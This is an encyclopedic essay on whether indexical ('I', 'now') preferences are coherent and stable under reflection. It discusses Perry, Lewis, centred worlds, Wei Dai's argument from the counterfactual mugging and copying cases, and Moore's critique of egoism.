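# Can Indexical Preferences Be Coherent and Survive Reflection?

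## What is an indexical preference?

An indexical preference is a preference about what happens to oneself, here or now, rather than to someone identified by name or description. A typical example is the preference that I feel no pain. The term comes from the study of language, where an indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it, where and when. Philosophers also call these preferences *de se*, Latin for "of oneself". They include ordinary selfish preferences, but also a parent's concern for "my children" and a patient's wish that the operation were over by now.

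Philosophers disagree about whether a thoughtful agent can keep holding indexical preferences. According to one argument, the agent can foresee that a later stage or a copy of itself, acting on the same preference, will choose against what the agent wants now. The agent then has reason to replace the preference with one that contains no "I" and no "now". Defenders of indexical preferences reject one or another step of this argument. Understanding either side requires knowing what the "I" adds to a preference, and explanations of that usually start with belief.

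### From belief to desire

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor, pushing his cart up one aisle and down the next, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Finally Perry realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

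Perry changed what he did because his beliefs changed, but it is hard to say which belief he gained. He had already believed, truly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The belief that John Perry is making a mess explains why he looked in his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". Likewise, a belief about "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" would make him check his cart only if he took himself to be that philosopher. He might also have the description wrong. If he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different store, his belief about the bearded philosopher would be false, but his belief that he was making a mess would still be true. Even pointing at the right man is not enough. Perry imagines seeing himself in mirrors at the ends of the counter without realizing it. He points and says,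 truly, that "he" is making a mess, but pushes his cart faster instead of looking in it.

"Now" works in the same way. A professor wants to be on time for a department meeting that he knows begins at noon. He sits still in his office until noon, then gets up. He believed all morning that the meeting begins at noon, but he has only just come to believe that it begins now. Perry finds it plausible that "I" and "now" together can replace the other indexicals, but sees no way to replace either with the other. A full account of what someone believes or wants must therefore include both a person and a time.

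Desires can differ in the same way. Suppose the man on the trail wants someone to help the shopper with the torn sack. He will send a clerk around the counter. If he wants help himself, he will call the clerk over to his own cart. One visit from the clerk would satisfy both desires, but they lead him to act differently until he learns that he is the shopper.

Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, separates the two kinds of want more sharply with a hospital case. Two amnesiacs, D and E, wake in identical wards. Each learns that he is one of the two, that E will probably recover smoothly, and that D has hours of painful surgery ahead. Each now wants not to be D. In some sense they want the same thing, but only E gets it. D's want also differs from wanting D not to be D, which nothing could satisfy. Nolan argues that attitudes about oneself are distinct states of mind and move people to act differently,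 whatever one decides about the words used to report them. Believing that I will undergo painful surgery is a different state from believing that D will, even if someone who realises that he is D may pass quickly from the second to the first. Nolan is replying to the suspicion that the difference lies only in how we report the want. On that view, D really does want D not to be D, as a deviant logician with a grudge against D might, and it would merely be misleading to describe D's want and the logician's in the same way.

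Critics dispute the general claim that there is something special about indexical thought, and in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* Perry (2022) explained what he had meant by "essential indexical" in 1979. The dispute over indexical preferences can start from the modest version of the claim, which is that wanting something for oneself can lead to different choices than wanting it for a person who happens to be oneself.

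### Centred worlds

Decision theory assigns numbers to outcomes, so outcomes must be specific enough to distinguish any two that the agent values differently. Decision theorists usually take an outcome to be a possible world, a complete way things could be, with every fact settled about who does what and when. A utility function u(w) gives each world w a number, and the agent prefers worlds with higher numbers. Such a preference is uncentred, meaning it ranks whole worlds without regard to which person the agent is in them or what time it is for the agent.

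Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, retells an example of W. V. Quine's in which a ranking of whole worlds is too coarse. A dog is chasing a cat, who wants to be on a roof and fears the dog's jaws. If a world contains two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws, we cannot say whether the cat wants or fears that world without knowing which of the two he would be. Quine suggested marking a point in each world as its centre, though he did not adopt this idea in the end. The cat then wants the worlds centred on a cat on a roof and fears those centred on a cat in a dog's jaws. Philosophers now usually mark a person and a time instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes a centred world as a triple of a world, a time and an individual, where the individual and time stand for "me, now". A utility function over centred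 worlds, u(w, i, t), gives the value of being individual i at time t in world w.

Lewis thinks all belief and desire is ultimately self-locating in this way, and he builds the "I" into what a person believes or wants. Perry puts it in the belief state instead. He proposes that everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state, but what each of them believes by being in that state depends on who they are. Both accounts allow two people to be motivated in the same way even though different facts would satisfy their desires. Lewis's centred worlds are more convenient for decision theory because probabilities and utilities can be assigned to them.

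An uncentred preference can be represented as a centred one by a function that takes the same value at every centre within a world, except when the preference concerns worlds where the agent doesn't exist. A triple (w, i, t) requires i to exist in w, and Nolan points out that many desires don't meet this condition. Some people wish they had never existed. He himself would much prefer a world in which his parents lived happily and childless to one in which kidnappers tortured them to death six months before his conception. A function u(w) can rank those two worlds, but a function that has to put him at the centre cannot, because he exists in neither. This seems to limit centred worlds as a general theory of desire, but it makes no difference when the agent exists in all the worlds being compared, as in most of the disputed cases.

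### Ann, Bob and the cake

Ann and Bob each want "that I get the cake", but there is only one cake. Ann gets it in world A, and Bob gets it in world B. The time is fixed at t. Getting the cake is worth 1, and going without is worth 0.

| | Ann at the centre | Bob at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| World A (Ann gets the cake) | u(A, Ann, t) = 1 | u(A, Bob, t) = 0 |
| World B (Bob gets the cake) | u(B, Ann, t) = 0 | u(B, Bob, t) = 1 |

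The table shows a single function over centred worlds, which Ann and Bob both hold. Ann prefers world A because it has the higher number in her column, and Bob prefers world B because it has the higher number in his. They could not rank the worlds in opposite orders if they shared an uncentred function, because that function would have to give world A a number both higher and lower than world B's.

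Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, finds the same pattern among copies of a single person. Two nationalists may both believe in "my country right or wrong" and still be enemies, because they live in different countries. Their preferences are the same in what he calls pronoun form, where "my" is kept, but differ when the pronoun is replaced with what it refers to. Selfish copies likewise share the preference "everything to me!", but each wants the gain for herself. Copies devoted to an impersonal cause, or to everyone's wellbeing equally, have the same preferences in both forms, so their preferences don't conflict.

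People who share a centred preference do not always conflict, however, and people can agree about worlds without sharing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reverse of the cake case. One person wants to lead, another wants to follow, and both prefer worlds in which the first leads and the second follows. Indexical preferences create a conflict only when they rank the options differently from different centres.

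Suppose instead that Ann wants "that Ann get the cake". This is an uncentred preference about a named person, with u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0. As long as Ann knows who she is, she will make the same choices about the cake under either preference. Bob would give Ann the cake if he had the uncentred preference, but eat it himself if he had the indexical one. The two preferences also value the worlds differently if Ann forgets who she is. Suppose she gives probability p to being Ann and 1 − p to being Bob. Under the indexical preference, world A is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p to her and world B is worth 1 − p, so she wants the cake to go to whichever person she is more likely to be. Under the uncentred preference, world A is worth 1 and world B is worth 0, whatever p is.

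A name or description can pick out the individual a preference is about only if it fits no one else. This problem arises in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), which uses utility functions over the whole history of a world. With such a function, a structure cannot have preferences about its own "personal happiness" without also having preferences about other structures identical to it. A function u(w, i, t) can still distinguish the duplicates, because its centre, the individual i at time t, picks out one of them.

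### Selfish and time-relative preferences

Ann's preference for the cake depends on i, the person at the centre. Other preferences depend on t, the time. Lewis wrote that by the next Wednesday evening he would be done with graduate admissions for the year, and would sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over", a phrase he took from Arthur Prior. He wanted to be at a time after the work. The dates alone would not please him, since he knew them beforehand and they didn't cheer him up then. In the notation, w and i stay the same and u(w, i, t) rises as t passes Wednesday.

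A preference can have one of these two kinds of dependence without the other. A prudent egoist who counts every hour of his own life equally has preferences that depend only on i. Someone who wants a famine to be over by now, whoever suffers in it, has a preference that depends only on t. Wanting my own pain to be past depends on both. Preferences that depend on i need not be selfish in the everyday sense, as the nationalists show. Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se*, finds indexicality in what the economist Amartya Sen calls the "chooser dependence" of preferences, and argues that the content of such a preference must include the person who decides.

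For some purposes, Lewis treats the subject of an attitude as a momentary slice of a person rather than the whole person. A man who lies awake wondering what time it is may know everything about his night as a whole, but his slice at 3:49 cannot tell what time it is. On this view, Ann on Monday and Ann on Wednesday are two centres, much as Ann and Bob are, and the cake table could describe one woman with a single cake to eat on one day or the other. The argument against indexical preferences relies on this similarity when it treats later stages and copies together.

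### Coherence, dynamic consistency and reflective stability

Someone who calls a preference irrational may mean any of several faults, and a preference can have one without the others.

Preferences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of decision theory at a single time. One axiom requires anyone who prefers x to y and y to z to prefer x to z. Ann's and Bob's rankings in the cake table both satisfy it. Their rankings conflict with each other, as rivals' preferences do, but that conflict is not a contradiction.

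An agent is dynamically consistent when its later choices match the ones it earlier preferred to make. Preferences that are coherent on each day can fail this test. On Monday, Ann prefers two cakes on Thursday to one on Wednesday, but on Wednesday she prefers one cake at once to two the next day. She need not have changed her mind. Suppose a cake eaten today counts for 1, a cake one day off for 0.4, two days off for 0.35 and three days off for 0.3. On Monday, the two cakes on Thursday are worth 0.6 to her and the single cake on Wednesday 0.35. On Wednesday, the two cakes are worth 0.8 and the single cake 1. The function u(w, i, t) is the same throughout, and only t has changed. Armstrong notes the usual worry that outsiders who can predict the change may sell such agents something now and buy it back later on worse terms.

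A preference is reflectively stable if its holder, judging by her own present preferences and able to change it, would keep it. Ann on Monday might well not keep hers, since she would like Wednesday's Ann to wait. But she could also get what she wants by binding her later self. Armstrong lists several ways people do this: they leave money in escrow, make a public commitment, or have themselves tied to the mast like Ulysses. These methods all leave the later preference as it was and stop the later self from acting on it. An agent with access to its own motivations could instead rewire them and remove the preference itself. So the fact that a later self will choose against Ann gives her a reason to remove the preference only if rewiring serves her better than binding.

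Preferences can also be consistent without being stable. Suppose that Ann has wanted cake all her life and has always chosen as she earlier wished to. Someone now offers her a fortune to lose her taste for it. She may well accept, given her present preferences, but it would be odd to conclude that she had been irrational to want cake.

Armstrong's theory assumes a form of consistency over time, in which an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future copy does not remember the commitment or has different preferences. By his account, selfish copies have different preferences, although they would all state them in the same words. Whether a selfish agent can count on her copies to honour a commitment therefore seems to depend on whether we compare their preferences with the pronoun left in or replaced.

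## Why might a reflective agent give up its indexical preferences?

An agent that can predict and change what its later selves will want may have a selfish reason to make them less selfish. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory on the forum LessWrong, made this point in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) and in the comments under it, and has come back to it several times since. The five premises below are a reconstruction of what this "de-indexicalization argument" needs to show both that agents will drop indexical preferences and that they ought to.

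1. Conflict: the agent can foresee that a later stage or copy of itself, with the same indexical preference, will choose something the agent now disprefers.
2. Present ranking: the agent judges changes to itself by its present ranking of outcomes.
3. Means: the agent can alter its later self at a cost smaller than the gain.
4. Successor: the alteration that best serves the present ranking puts an uncentred preference in place of the indexical one.
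5. Defect: a preference that its holder would replace on reflection is irrational to hold.

Premises 1 to 4 imply only that a reflective agent with an indexical preference will replace it with an uncentred one. Premise 5 adds that the agent should not have the indexical preference at all. Someone can accept that the agent will replace the preference without accepting that having it is a mistake. It is harder to call the preference a mistake while denying that the agent will replace it, because premise 5 applies only to preferences that their holders would replace, and premises 1 to 4 are the grounds for counting indexical preferences among these.

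### What supports each premise

The example of Ann's cakes already satisfies premise 1, because she can work out on Monday that she will take the single cake on Wednesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general danger that some preference structures can lead a person to make a series of decisions that serves her larger, ongoing concerns very badly.

Under Premise 2, Monday's Ann decides by her own ranking whether to change what Wednesday's Ann will want, even though Wednesday's Ann would oppose any change. Dai thinks this describes artificial agents better than people. On current theories, he writes, an AI would use its decision theory to judge that same theory, and would modify itself if the theory fell short. Humans judge themselves by something he finds mysterious and calls "normativity" or "philosophy". So a person might conclude that a preference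 was mistaken, or that it was fine, for reasons unrelated to how well it serves her present wishes.

The third premise concerns how hard it is for an agent to change its preferences. By Monday's figures, Ann gains 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25 if Wednesday's Ann waits, so she will make the change if she loses less than that in making it. This may be too hard for a person, since few of us can talk ourselves out of impatience in two days, but a program with access to its own code might do it with almost no effort.

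The argument depends most on premise 4. Ann could bind her later self instead of rewiring it. A supporter of the argument can reply that binding handles only one conflict at a time, and only conflicts the agent foresees, whereas an uncentred preference shared by the agent and its successors removes the source of them all. The new preference need not be altruistic, either. It could be "that Ann get the cake", because, as Dai has pointed out, an agent can value some of its copies more than others without having indexical values, provided the valuation does not change over time or with what the agent observes.

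The offer of a fortune to lose one's taste for cake looks like a counterexample to premise 5. The argument needs a narrower reading of the premise, on which the preference itself causes the trouble. Ann's case fits this reading because her preference for cake sooner rather than later causes trouble without any outside bribe. Acting on that preference on Wednesday leaves her worse off by the standard of the same preference on Monday. A preference that predictably interferes with its own satisfaction seems more open to criticism than one that somebody pays its holder to drop.

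### Three ways to build a selfish agent

In a 2011 post, Dai assumes that human values are at least partly selfish and asks how a designer could build selfishness into a decision-maker. He finds three candidates in existing theory.

An agent might value only its own perceptions. Dai's model for this is AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward through its own input channel. Alternatively, when creating the agent, the designer could give it a fixed utility function over whole worlds and write a detailed description of the agent into that function. The agent would then favour whoever fits the description. Dai connects this design with his own updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. Or the agent could start out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stop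 caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

In centred-worlds terms, the agent with the built-in description has an uncentred preference about a particular person. The perceiving agent and the narrowing agent have indexical preferences, because what they favour depends on what they have perceived so far, which depends on who they are and what time it is for them.

Dai holds that the perceiving agent and the narrowing agent are not reflectively consistent, which is to say that each would change itself if it could. He has no such complaint about the agent with the built-in description, but he thinks humans cannot have started out that way, because nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. It seems plausible to him that we are one of the unstable kinds, or that we once were and have since turned ourselves into the stable kind. (He leaves open whether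 we should freeze our values in that way or rewind them to what they were before our first observation.)

One commenter thought Dai was asking for too much, because a brain can point to the person it is in without containing a description of them. The commenter compared this to a stored file position, which leads to the right data as long as it stays on the same computer, even if someone moves the computer to another room. This seems right as an explanation of how a person could come to have selfish values. It doesn't show that those values are stable, and copying the person can cause problems for values that depend on such a pointer.

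### The counterfactual mugging

To show that two of his designs are unstable, Dai uses a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is an imaginary being who never lies and perfectly predicts what anyone would do. Suppose Omega tells Ann that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. It adds that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if she is someone who would hand over the $100 on tails.

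Paying looks absurd from where Ann stands. She loses $100 and gets nothing for it, since the coin has already landed. But if someone had described the game to her before the toss, she would have compared two policies:

- Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.
- Refuse on tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.

Before the toss, then, she would want to be a person who pays, but afterwards she would rather keep the money. Nesov notes that with advance notice she could commit herself to paying by signing a contract that fines her $1,000 for refusing. In his story, she first hears of the game after the toss, so only a standing disposition to pay would have helped her. A defender of premise 4 needs cases like this, where the agent cannot bind herself in advance.

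Nesov also stipulates that Ann will never meet Omega again, so she cannot pay in the hope of winning a later round. He adds that the coin is deterministic, so even if physics contains many branching worlds, it lands tails in practically all of them. Ann therefore can't console herself with the thought that another Ann received the $10,000.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, Ann should refuse to pay under both causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, and evidential decision theory, which counts whatever an act is evidence for. Under updateless decision theory, she should pay, because her policy affects what she gets on heads as well as on tails.

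Dai's two unstable designs both refuse to pay. When the narrowing agent sees tails, it stops caring about anyone who saw heads, including the version of itself that would have collected the prize. Dai's example of the perceiving agent is a simplified AIXI that considers only two environments possible, one with heads and one with tails, and gives each a probability of 0.5. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the tails environment a probability of 1. Paying now has an expected value of −$100, so it keeps the money. Before the toss, either agent would have preferred to be built differently.

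Some readers doubted that this analysis applies to AIXI itself. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable worlds, so one commenter argued that it can't find itself, or a copy of itself, in any world it considers. This objection affects AIXI more than Dai's point, because an ordinary egoist who updates on the coin will refuse for the same reason as the simplified version of AIXI.

A more troubling reply comes from the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, where someone invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose Ann will meet one of the two, and the probability that it is No-mega is q. Resolving to pay Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) to her, and resolving to refuse is worth $10,000 × q, so paying is the better policy only if q is below about 0.33. Others answered that Nesov's story stipulates Omega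 and gives Ann no reason to believe in No-mega. Even so, the example makes the case for self-modification depend, awkwardly, on which strange predictors an agent is likely to meet.

### The copying case

A commenter on Dai's post said the mugging seemed to have no right answer, and asked whether it was the only objection to the perceiving agent. Dai replied with a case he thought people might accept more easily. An egoist is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself (A) and 2 units for the other copy (B). Dai says that before the copying, the egoist would prefer its future copy to choose B. But if the copy is the same kind of egoist, it will choose A. So the egoist has a reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent before it is copied.

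Why does the egoist prefer B beforehand? That depends on how much it regards each of the two copies as "me", which Dai doesn't spell out. Call the copy with the choice the chooser. Let the egoist give weight p to the chooser and 1 − p to the other copy. The weights could be probabilities, if the egoist thinks it will wake up as one of the two and doesn't know which. They could also be shares of concern, if it thinks that it will in some sense continue as both. Either way, the options are worth

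- A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- B: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2(1 − p)

The egoist values A at p and B at 2(1 − p), so it prefers B whenever p is below 2/3. With equal weights, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 1. After the copying, the chooser knows which copy it is and counts only itself, so p is 1. It now values A at 1 and B at 0, and chooses A.

We can use the same figures to quantify premise 3. Before copying, the egoist gains 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p if the chooser takes B instead of A. With equal weights, the gain is half a unit, so any alteration that sacrifices less than half a unit of pleasure is worth making.

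An egoist with p at or above 2/3 sees no conflict to fix. She might believe, for example, that she will remain in her original body and that the copy will be a stranger. If the original chooses, then p = 1 and she is content for it to take A. But the case doesn't specify which of the two chooses. If the new copy does, then p = 0, and she would much prefer that it choose B, but it will choose A and leave her with nothing. The threshold also rises with the payoff from B. If B gives the other copy b units instead of 2, the egoist prefers B whenever p is below b/(b + 1), which is 0.9 for b = 9. So for any egoist who gives both copies some weight, there is a version of the case in which premise 1 holds. An egoist avoids the conflict in every version only if she thinks that neither copy will be her, in which case she has no stake in the choice.

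The narrowing agent has the same difficulty. Before the copying, it cares about both future copies because both will share every observation it has made so far. Then one copy observes that it is the chooser and stops caring about the other, which doesn't make that observation. The commenter's stored file position also fails once someone duplicates the whole computer, because both machines then hold the same number and each uses it to find its own file.

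### Why copying is the clearer test

Ann might refuse to pay Omega even if she were unselfish. Suppose she would give every dollar she gets to famine relief and does not care who donates the money. Before the toss, she wants to pay on tails, because that policy raises $4,950 for famine relief on average. Once she learns that the coin landed tails, paying would take $100 from famine relief and raise nothing, so she refuses if she cares only about what actually happens. Her preference is uncentred throughout. She changes her mind because she learns which world is actual and stops giving weight to the other one.

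In the copying case, everyone knows from the start which world is actual. It contains two copies, one of whom will get to choose. Both pleasures on offer are real, and the chooser can bring about either. The chooser learns only which copy it is. An impartial agent would not care about that, and would choose B both before and after learning it, because B produces more pleasure (2 rather than 1). So the egoist's shift from B to A comes from its indexical preference. The case also has no Omega, so the worry about No-mega does not arise.

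| | Copying: wants before, does after | Mugging: wants before, does after |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist who updates | B, then A | Pay, then refuse |
| Impartial agent who updates | B, then B | Pay, then refuse |
| Impartial agent who is updateless | B, then B | Pay, then pay |

The egoist in the table has p below 2/3, and the updating agents care only about the world they believe to be actual. The egoist and the impartial agent who updates differ only in the copying column.

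The distinction came up again when Dai argued with Anthony DiGiovanni, who rejects updateless decision theory without being an egoist. DiGiovanni says that he intrinsically cares only about the real world, and he asked whether Dai's "indexical values" included that attitude or only self-interest. Dai accepted that the attitude could lead even an altruist to reject the updateless theory, but he found it puzzling. In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, he points out that the later self has learned more about which world is real, and he asks why the earlier self should then want to override it. DiGiovanni answered that the later self has different incentives. He had in mind a driver who gives lifts only to people he predicts will pay him at a cash machine on arrival. The earlier self does better if the driver predicts payment, but the later self, already at the machine, does better by walking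 off. DiGiovanni sees nothing odd in that and would not call it a difference in values.

Their disagreement matters for the mugging, where someone has to decide whether an unreal prize has any value. It doesn't affect the copying case, because DiGiovanni's altruist would choose B at every point.

### The 2023 restatement

In September 2023 Dai published a list of open problems raised by work on updateless decision theory. The first was the claim that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. Dai wrote that updateless decision theory "solves" this problem (the quotation marks are his) by assuming that the agent has no such values. This assumption is built into the agent's utility function, which takes whole worlds as its input and has no place for a centre, so the theory cannot express a preference such as "that I get the cake". Dai acknowledged that humans do seem to have indexical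 values, and asked what to do about that. He also said he was not sure that the updateless approach was on the right track at all.

In another discussion, Dai came close to stating premises 1 to 4 in one sentence. He wrote that we can't just say that people with indexical values should use causal decision theory, because as soon as they could modify themselves, they would have an incentive to stop using it and to give up those values. He did not say that they are irrational in the meantime. He still considers this a big open problem, which suggests he is more confident that such people would change themselves than that they are irrational. Vanessa Kosoy went further in the 2023 thread and called it a failure of rationality not to care about one's copies.

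Another participant in that thread replied to Dai's first item that non-indexical values are not reflectively consistent either if the agent is "updateful", meaning that it revises its probabilities as it learns and acts on the new ones. The case of Ann and the famine shows that this is correct. In the mugging, replacing the indexical preference with an uncentred one, which is the best alteration according to premise 4, isn't enough. The agent would still refuse to pay, and would still wish beforehand that it wouldn't, unless it also changed how it responds to evidence. And if instability under reflection is a defect, according to premise 5, then updating altruists have it too, so it isn't peculiar to indexical preferences. The reply doesn't affect the copying case, where an uncentred preference is enough to remove the conflict.

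Another commenter in the thread thought Dai's slogan was too general, because his 2011 post had criticized particular designs for a selfish agent. There might be an undiscovered kind of self-concern that is stable under reflection and possible for humans. The commenter suggested that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy should follow the interests of the original. To work in the copying case, the rule would also have to apply to a copy that knows it is not the original. That copy would choose B for someone else's benefit. The commenter wasn't certain that this rule still counts as indexical, and it looks more like Dai's built-in description, a preference about one particular individual that every copy shares. That would make it an example of the replacement that premise 4 predicts.

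### Assumptions about artificial agents

Two 2025 papers on artificial agents bear on individual premises, though neither is about indexical preferences. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change and that they will go on maximizing expected utility at later choices, and it calls these assumptions standard. It also defines utility over final outcomes. If those outcomes are uncentred, an agent and its later selves rank them alike, so the agent never faces the conflict in premise 1. Such a model describes agents as they would be after replacing their indexical preferences, so it cannot be used to determine whether an indexical agent would replace them.

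*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) takes it as a fact that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives in the way that people change their desires. Premise 3 requires only that Dai's egoist have some easy way to affect what its successor will want. If it required the egoist to deliberate its way to a new desire as a person might, it would have been false of the AI agents of the time. The paper mentions systems that can modify their own reward models to a limited extent. Whether a limited change is enough depends on the conflict. In the copying case, the successor only has to give the other copy's pleasure a little more than half the weight it gives its own.

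## Are preferences over centred worlds coherent?

If indexical preferences violated the axioms of decision theory at a single time, an agent would have reason to drop them at once, and Dai's argument, which looks ahead to copies and later selves, would be unnecessary. Some philosophers have made charges of this kind. G. E. Moore called egoism self-contradictory, and Thomas Nagel once argued that a purely selfish reason splits a person from her view of herself as one person among many. Lewis's account of desire is useful for testing these charges because it specifies what indexical preferences are about.

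### The two gods

Lewis imagines two gods who inhabit the same world and know exactly which world it is. One throws manna from the tallest mountain, and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest. Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, and the gods can tell whether any such set contains their world, so they know every true proposition. Yet neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, so neither can tell where he is looking from.

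A god who found out which god he is would learn something, although he has no propositions left to learn. Lewis concludes that the god would come to ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain, which he has and the other god lacks. Lewis then treats all belief as ascribing a property to oneself. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of inhabiting a world where it does. Each proposition corresponds to exactly one property of this kind, so nothing is lost when properties replace propositions as the objects of belief. But some properties correspond to no proposition, because some inhabitants of a world have them and others don't.

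Lewis's two gods can know exactly which world they live in while neither knows which of its two mountains he is on. One might object that they are ignorant of a proposition, because there may be a second world, just like theirs in every quality, in which they have traded places, and neither knows which of these worlds is his. Lewis grants the second world for the sake of argument, but lets the gods know that they don't live in it. Each god could still be on either mountain, for all he knows.

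The example works for desire too. Suppose the gods want to inhabit exactly the world they are in and no other, so their preferences over worlds are as specific as possible, but neither much cares which god he is. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want more than he did before, and no change in his ranking of worlds could express the difference.

Lewis doesn't regard indexical wants as second-rate. He compares a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, to a snob who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want to be located somewhere nice, the crusader among possible worlds and the snob in ordinary space. He expects the comparison to raise our opinion of the snob more than it lowers our opinion of the crusader.

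Robert Stalnaker did the most to develop the rival theory, on which sets of uncentred worlds are enough. Ninan writes in *Self-Location and Other-Location* that Stalnaker later accepted a modified version of the centred-worlds theory.

### Expected utility with centres

Lewis asks what happens to decision theory if all attitudes are self-locating. "Answer: very little," he writes. We put centred worlds, or the inhabitants of worlds, where worlds used to be, and "All else is just as before." The value of an act a is then

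V(a) = Σ P(w, i, t | a) u(w, i, t)

The sum runs over all centred worlds. P(w, i, t | a) is the probability the agent gives to being individual i at time t in world w, supposing she does a.

Causal decision theorists replace this conditional probability because it can be high when an act is evidence for an outcome but doesn't cause it. In *Letters from long ago*, Rabinowicz (2009) describes an option's expected utility as the sum of its utilities in different worlds, each weighted by the agent's credence in that world. A causal theorist can sum over centres instead, so that each term is P(w, i, t) × u(a; w, i, t), where u(a; w, i, t) is the utility that doing a would have for someone at that centre.

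Lewis illustrates the use of centres with Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has read enough to know that there are two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford and one in Widener, and that he is one of them. The way out is downstairs at Stanford and upstairs at Widener. Each man may go up or down, so there are four kinds of world. Lingens may be either man in each, so there are eight cases. Let 1 mean that Lingens gets out.

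| | Lingens is at Stanford | Lingens is at Widener |
|---|---|---|
| Both men go down | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford man down, Widener man up | 1 | 1 |
| Stanford man up, Widener man down | 0 | 0 |
| Both men go up | 0 | 1 |

The first row describes one kind of world, and Lingens likes it or dislikes it depending on which man he is. A function u(w) can assign that kind of world only one value. Suppose he gives probability 0.7 to being at Stanford, whichever way he decides to go. Going down has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and going up has expected utility 0.3, so he should go down.

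### Why the axioms carry over

The axioms of decision theory constrain the form of a ranking but not what it ranks. Let x, y and z be gambles over centred worlds.

- Completeness: the agent prefers x to y, prefers y to x, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z.
- Independence: she prefers x to y if and only if she prefers a gamble giving x with probability p and z otherwise to one giving y with probability p and z otherwise, for any p above 0.

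Anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies all three. The ranking is complete because, of any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal, and it is transitive because "higher than" is transitive. It satisfies independence because the two mixed gambles are worth pV(x) + (1 − p)V(z) and pV(y) + (1 − p)V(z), which share their last term, so the first is worth more exactly when V(x) is greater than V(y).

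John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the converse in the 1940s. If a ranking of gambles satisfies these axioms and a further one about continuity, some utility function represents it. Their proof doesn't depend on the internal structure of the outcomes, so each outcome can be a triple of world, person and time instead of a world.

Completeness does become more demanding, since it now requires Ann to compare being herself in one world with being Bob in another. Someone who is certain who she is never has to make that comparison and may find it baffling. But the two amnesiacs in Nolan's hospital easily make a similar comparison, since each would rather turn out to be E than D. Ordinary decision theory also requires agents to rank outcomes they will never have to choose between.

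Worlds in which the agent never exists, which troubled Nolan, require a small change to the set of outcomes. Turner, in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, traces the problem to Lewis's account of what it is for an attitude to fit a world. If a belief is true in a world only when the believer has a certain property there, then none of her beliefs is true in a world without her, not even the belief that there is no world peace. A decision theorist can add the worlds without the agent to the set of outcomes, as points with no centre, and rank them alongside the rest, because the axioms apply to the mixed set too.

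Learning is harder to accommodate. Under the usual rule, conditionalisation, an agent who gets new evidence adopts the probabilities she previously had on the supposition of that evidence, so she never loses a certainty. But someone who is sure at two minutes to midnight that it is not yet midnight ought to lose that certainty if she lies awake. Schwarz, in *Lewis on updating and self-location*, complains that nearly every paper on the subject quotes Lewis's "very little" as if it endorsed conditionalisation for centred worlds. He finds little evidence that Lewis ever held that view, and cites a 1996 footnote in which Lewis himself questions the rule, using the example of a sleepless night. Whatever the right rule is, calculating V(a) requires only the agent's probabilities when she chooses.

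### Moore on "my own good"

In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore attacks egoism, the doctrine that each person ought to regard his own greatest happiness as the only good thing. He wanted to refute Henry Sidgwick, who had held that egoism is rational. When I speak of "my own good", Moore argues, the thing I get can be mine, and so can my possession of it, but the goodness of either cannot. So if it is good that I have something, it is "good absolutely", and everyone else has as much reason to aim at my having it as I do. Egoism then implies that each of many different things is the only good thing, which Moore calls "an absolute contradiction" and considers a complete refutation of the theory.

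If h(w, i) is the happiness of person i in world w, then on Moore's reading a single ranking of worlds, u(w), has to agree with both h(w, Ann) and h(w, Bob). This is a real contradiction when there is only one cake, because no ranking can agree with both. But an egoist can instead hold that u(w, i, t) = h(w, i), a single function whose value can differ from person to person. Michael Ridge formulates egoism similarly in *Reasons for Action*, as the view that there is reason for an agent to do something just in case his doing it would promote his welfare. The word "his" works as a variable that refers to whichever agent is being considered.

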